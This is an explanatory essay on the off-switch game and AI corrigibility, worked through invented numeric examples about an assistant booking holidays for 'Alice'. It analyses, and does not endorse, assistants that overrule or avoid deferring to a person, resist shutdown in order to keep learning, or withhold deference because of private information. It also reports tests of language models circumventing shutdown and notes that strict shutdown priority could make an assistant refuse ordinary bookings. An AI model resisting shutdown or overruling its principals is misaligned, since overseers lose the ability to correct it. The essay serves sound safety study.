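An assistant that doubts its prior can turn to Alice. It can ask what she wants and then decide for itself, or it can defer, which means proposing a holiday and letting her approve or stop it. Whether it has a reason to do either depends on how it handles its doubts. (The calculations about Alice, and those that extend Neth's hotel example, are again invented.)

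### Why free information is worth having

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Evidence is free if getting it changes neither the options nor their value. In an example from Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel isn't free, because it makes the novel less enjoyable.

Suppose an agent will learn which of several findings E₁, E₂ and so on is true before it chooses an action *a*. Good's theorem is

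$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[a \mid E_k] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The right side is the value of choosing now. The action that is best now will still be available after each possible finding, and the agent will replace it only with one that looks better by then. The expected value of choosing after the finding therefore can't be lower than the value of choosing now.

With a prior of 0.5, the assistant's best booking for Alice is worth 5. If it waits to see which magazine she buys, it will book the trek when she buys a climbing magazine and the beach when she buys a spa magazine, and either booking will be worth 8. Seeing the magazine first is therefore worth 3. The proof assumes that the agent has a single prior, maximizes expected utility, updates by Bayes' theorem, and is certain that it will continue to do so.

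### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies similar reasoning to a robot that a person may want to stop. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It doesn't know U but has a probability distribution over its value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

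A human who judges perfectly allows the action only if U is at least 0, so deferring yields max(U, 0), which is never less than acting or switching off would yield. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both on average. Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, gives the example of an assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel, whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that the user approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

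The more uncertain the robot is, the more it gains by deferring. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 5, deferring to a perfect judge adds 0.4 to its expected utility when the standard deviation is 5 and 2.0 when it is 10. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, so even the slightest chance of human error would make it act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always bad, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

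For a human who sometimes errs, let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U, and let C be the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot's belief is normal with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

The second term is what the robot would lose if the human pressed the switch at random. The first term offsets this loss to the extent that she is more likely to allow better actions, and it matters more when the robot is uncertain. If her decisions are unrelated to U, the first term is zero and the robot never gains by deferring.

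A simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggests that designers should not make a robot as uncertain as possible. When the researchers varied the spread of the robot's beliefs, it was most useful to its customers when the spread matched the real uncertainty. Extra doubt strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

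### A perfect judge and a set of priors

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer even though it is uncertain. The first is that it might not value information. Good's theorem doesn't cover agents with credal sets, or agents that give special weight to bad outcomes, and such agents sometimes prefer not to know. Designers may have good reasons to build them, since people are often cautious in the same way.

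This objection doesn't affect the original game, because the human in it judges perfectly, which makes deferring at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U. Deferring therefore has at least as high an expected value under every prior in any credal set. Suppose the beach is fully booked, and the assistant can book the trek, book the city break or defer to Alice. If she always judges correctly, deferring yields 10 if she wants adventure and 4 if she wants rest. With priors from 0.3 to 0.7, its expected value is between 5.8 and 8.2, compared with 3 to 7 for the trek and 4 for the city break. Maximin, minimax regret, maximality and E-admissibility all select deferring.

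Neth adds that an agent may doubt its own updating. Exact updating by Bayes' theorem is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it. Any doubt about whether it will update correctly can make it rational to refuse free information in some situations. This matters if the assistant hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself, but not if her decision takes effect automatically, because then the assistant doesn't have to update.

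### How an answer can blur a belief

A problem arises when the assistant doesn't know how reliable Alice's answers are. Bradley and Steele illustrate it with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The probability of black is exactly 0.5, so a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white has an expected value of 1. If you learn which urn the coin selected, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value anything from −1 to 3. This is an example of dilation, because the probability becomes imprecise whichever urn the coin selected.

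Suppose the probability that Alice wants adventure (H1) is exactly 0.5, and the options are the trek and the city break. When asked "adventure or rest?", she answers correctly with a probability *r* between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of H1 becomes *r* if she answers "adventure" and 1 − *r* if she answers "rest". Either way, it lies anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so the trek is worth from 1 to 9.

Under maximin, the assistant will book the city break after either answer, because the trek might be worth only 1. If it foresees this, it values asking at 4. Booking the trek without asking is worth 5, so it won't ask, and it would give up almost 1 unit of utility to avoid hearing the answer.

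The table shows how this depends on what the assistant knows about Alice's reliability.

| Probability that Alice answers correctly | Trek after "adventure" | Trek after "rest" | Asking, under maximin | Booking the trek now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 5 to 9 | 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 7 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Exactly 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 6.5 | 5 |
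| 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

If the designer can rule out values of *r* below 0.6, the assistant loses nothing by asking, and if *r* is above 0.6, it has a positive reason to ask. This assumption is easy to defend for most questions about holidays, but it concerns how Alice's answers relate to what she wants, which her behaviour alone can't establish.

Under minimax regret, the assistant books the trek whichever answer it gets. After either answer, the trek can fall short of the city break by at most 3, while the city break can fall short of the trek by 5. The assistant doesn't use the answer, but getting it does no harm, so minimax regret doesn't lead the assistant to avoid the question here.

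### Planning ahead

Every prior in Alice's credal set satisfies Good's theorem by itself, yet the set as a whole can favour ignorance. Bradley and Steele explain this by treating the set as a committee. One member thinks that Alice answers correctly 90% of the time, so it would like to ask her, then book the trek if she says "adventure" and the city break if she says "rest". It values this plan at 6.5. Another thinks that she is right only 10% of the time and also values asking at 6.5, but with the bookings reversed. Each would vote to ask if it could make the booking afterwards. But both know that the committee will make the booking using maximin and choose the city break, which is worth 4 to each of them, so they vote not to ask.

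Bradley and Steele compare the committee to Odysseus, who wants to hear the sirens but knows their song will make him jump overboard, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. In their view, a rational agent treats its own later choices as facts to predict, even if it would now prefer different ones.

Maximality and E-admissibility give a better result than maximin. Whichever answer the assistant gets, both rules permit it to book either the trek or the city break, so it can't predict which it will book. For the committee member who trusts Alice, asking could be worth 6.5, 5, 4 or 2.5, depending on which booking follows each answer. Not asking is worth 5, which falls within this range, so the assistant may ask or not.

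Bradley and Steele prove that getting free evidence is always permissible under either rule. By Good's theorem, asking has at least as high an expected value as not asking under each member, provided that the option chosen after each answer is the one with the highest expected value under that member. Both rules always permit these options, so asking could always turn out at least as well as not asking. Bradley and Steele conclude that requiring a rational agent never to pay to avoid evidence is too strong, and that the requirement should instead be that avoiding evidence is never the only permissible choice.

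They also argue that no decision rule for credal sets can do better. Any such rule that ranks every pair of options must violate the requirement that mixing two options with a third leaves their order unchanged. If the violation reverses a preference, there is some situation in which an agent with foresight will give something up to avoid information. The same objection applies to the smooth ambiguity model.

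Permission to ask is a weak safety guarantee, because an assistant that is merely permitted to ask might never do so. But a designer can add a rule requiring the assistant to ask whenever asking is free and permissible. Bradley and Steele's theorem shows that this rule never conflicts with maximality or E-admissibility, though it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow the answer.

An assistant could also choose a whole plan in advance and carry it out, as with Elga's two bets. Under maximin, it would then compare these plans:

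| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Ask, then book the trek whatever she says | 5 |
| Ask, then book the city break whatever she says | 4 |
| Ask, then follow her answer | 2.5 to 6.5 |
| Ask, then do the opposite | 2.5 to 6.5 |

The best plan is to ask and ignore the answer, which is only as good as not asking. Planning ahead therefore removes the assistant's incentive to avoid information but doesn't give it a reason to use that information. If asking took even a moment of Alice's time, the assistant wouldn't ask.

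### When "no" might be a mistake

Neth's second objection applies even to an ordinary agent with a single prior. Suppose that the value of the hotel is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it outright is worth 40. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she approves and the hotel is then worth 45 on average. Now suppose that her reply is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because the assistant mishears her or because she deceives herself about what she wants. Deferring is then worth

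$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 + 0.1\,\varepsilon \times (-5) = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

so the assistant does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) helps explain why the limit is so low. It describes the game with five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. It follows that deferring beats acting when the harm her correct refusals prevent is greater than the benefit her mistaken refusals destroy. In the hotel example, the correct refusals prevent an average harm of only 0.5, because a bad booking is unlikely and never very bad. Each mistaken refusal loses a benefit of 45 on average, so it takes very few of them to outweigh the harm prevented.

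All the conditions of Good's theorem hold in this example, so the assistant still values information. Neth resolves the apparent conflict by distinguishing deferring from learning. An assistant that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and booking anyway. If ε is 2%, deferring is worth 39.7, but hearing the reply and then choosing freely is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. In this example, the assistant refuses to defer exactly when it would overrule her.

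Neth's human is as likely to err when the hotel is worth 90 to her as when it is worth 1. People presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as in the Boltzmann model. If her mistakes follow that model, the assistant should defer as long as she gets less than about 8% of her answers wrong. This weakens the example, but the difficulty remains because a more confident assistant tolerates fewer errors. If the hotel is worth anything from −1 to 99 and her error rate doesn't depend on the stakes, the assistant should stop deferring once she gets about one in 10,000 answers wrong.

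Doubt about the prior can help here. Suppose the assistant gives its flat prior a weight of 0.9 and lets the other 0.1 follow any distribution between −10 and 90. Under maximin, booking outright is now worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 10 = 35, and deferring is worth 36.45 − 37.9ε. The assistant therefore defers until the error rate reaches 3.8%, about three times the previous limit. Imprecision about what Alice wants strengthens the case for deferring to her, while imprecision about how reliably she answers weakens it. (A single prior that puts the extra 0.1 on the worst outcome has the same effect as the credal set here.)

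When signals can be misleading, whether the assistant lets Alice stop it depends on its prior over reward functions. Neth accepts that an assistant with good reason to think Alice mistaken should overrule her, if that prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people when designers can't write down the right reward function, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to specify. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which an AI has a plan to halt climate change that will also turn the sky orange permanently. If the AI is confident that people will approve and thinks they might answer wrongly, it goes ahead without asking.

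Designers could make an assistant assume that people never send misleading signals. Neth objects that an agent with such a poor model of people would do badly at many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. The assistant would also believe everything it heard, including answers given by mistake.

### Learning from a person's choices before deferring

In the original game, the robot's belief about U is simply given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the robot learns it. The human first sends a message that consists of her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses them to update a Gaussian process, the same kind of prior over whole utility functions that they used to study incomparable options. It then has a new option to propose in place of the one she has now, and it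 can impose the new option, leave things as they are or defer to her. They prove the following results about deferring:

| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human always chooses correctly | As good as the best alternative | Always best |
| Human sometimes errs | Never best | Best only if her errors cost less than her knowledge adds |

So if people make mistakes, a robot has a reason to defer only if it represents its own uncertainty. The results are much the same if the human has one utility function but can't distinguish options that differ only slightly. If she has several conflicting utility functions and applies each correctly, neither imposing the new option nor leaving things as they are is ever better than deferring.

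Asking may also carry a utility penalty. If there is any penalty, however small, a robot that is certain of the person's utilities never defers, even to someone who always chooses correctly. An uncertain robot defers only if it expects to gain more than the penalty. In Neth's hotel example, that gain is at most 0.5, so the assistant has a reason not to ask a user whose annoyance at each question exceeds 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values the off switch shouldn't assign a penalty to sending the robot messages.

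The model was tested in 1,000 simulations. Each one drew a random utility function and generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and the robot then chose between acting, deferring and doing nothing. The simulations compared four ways of computing the robot's beliefs. A robot that used only the single most probable utility function never deferred, as the theorem predicts. The other three methods kept some uncertainty and led to similar decisions, although some approximated the correct beliefs much more crudely than others. This is encouraging, because exact calculation is infeasible for large systems.

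In the model, both players know the prior, which Benavoli and colleagues think is unlikely in real applications. They leave open how far their results depend on this assumption, and ask whether designers could construct priors that favour deferring, especially for high-stakes decisions. The simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot would be less useful if such a prior exaggerated the real uncertainty. That loss may be acceptable when a mistake would be irreversible, but hardly for a low-stakes task such as booking a weekend trip.

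Alice also can't judge a proposal well if she lacks information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown when it plays optimally, even though it shares the human's goal and the human is perfectly rational. Suppose Alice would refuse the trek because she remembers a dangerous bridge, and the assistant knows that a new bridge has replaced it but can't tell her. The assistant can serve her better by booking the trek without asking.

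More surprisingly, Garber and colleagues found that letting the human and the AI exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less. The assistant may have been deferring only because Alice alone knew whether her knee had healed. If she can tell it in a single word, the assistant knows about both the knee and the bridge and no longer needs to ask. Communication never lowers their expected joint payoff, but it can remove the AI's reason to wait for approval.

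### When there is nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited by its assumption that the human's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

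The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this point into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that MIRI aimed it at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours assistance games. Suppose that Alice wants to switch the assistant off and book a holiday herself before it has seen her magazine. She knows what she wants but knows of few holidays, so her own booking would be worth 6. The assistant's best booking now would be worth 5, so it has a reason to let her. But if it can stay on until she buys the magazine, its booking will be worth 8, which gives it a reason to resist. This reason follows from Good's theorem, as did the assistant's earlier reason to consult Alice.

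Once the assistant has learned everything it can, it averages over the remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had one fixed reward function. Suppose that after years of watching Alice, it gives H1 a probability of 0.999 and thinks that she answers wrongly 2% of the time. If she refuses a trek, the probability falls only to 0.95. The trek is still worth 9.5, compared with 4 for the city break, so the assistant would overrule her. A second refusal would reduce the probability to 0.29 if her mistakes were independent, and the assistant would then give way. But suppose it instead thinks there is a 2% chance that she has a fixed habit of talking herself out of adventures, and that otherwise she always answers correctly. The first refusal again reduces the probability to 0.95, but further refusals don't change it, because someone with that habit would refuse every time.

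A designer might try to prevent this by making the assistant believe that it can't learn what Alice wants by watching her. The assistant would then have no reason to let her switch it off, because it would believe that her pressing the off switch also reveals nothing about what she wants.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that a fully updated assistant is dangerous only if it is wrong. If its prior gave some probability to Alice's true reward function, its model of her mistakes was accurate and it had enough evidence, then it has learned what she wants, and overruling her gets her a better holiday. On this view, the objection is about bad priors and limited evidence, which are problems for any kind of value learning. That seems correct, but it concedes most of the critics' point. They value an off switch as protection against exactly those errors, and an assistant that has made them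 will be as confident in overruling Alice as one that hasn't.

A more modest defence is that no system will be fully updated for a long time. Until then, a system's uncertainty gives it some reason to ask, and designers can use the time to improve their models of human error. They could also let a system learn from existing data and examine its conclusions before giving it any power to act. How much this helps depends on how well they can recognize wrong conclusions.

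Other researchers seek obedience that doesn't depend on the AI's uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that already tries to maximize a human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. It offers a construction that works with any goal. *The Veto Variable* discusses a proposal by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to reward deference directly in training. This could make deference a stable habit, but it might not carry over to situations unlike those in training. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utilities to guarantee that an agent accepts correction. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this approach ranks the utilities in strict order of priority and doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about preferences.

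In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues also favour strict priority. They cite tests in which 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over what a user writes. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth a fixed bonus of 100, an agent will disobey whenever finishing its task is worth more than that. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make obedience infinitely more valuable than any task.

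Giving shutdown strict priority over usefulness would protect Alice's off switch even if the assistant were certain it knew best. But few actions have exactly zero chance of interfering with shutdown, so the assistant would accept any loss of usefulness to make that chance slightly smaller, and might refuse to book anything. To avoid this, the designer would have to decide which chances are small enough to ignore, but the assistant could then take those small risks repeatedly, and they could add up.
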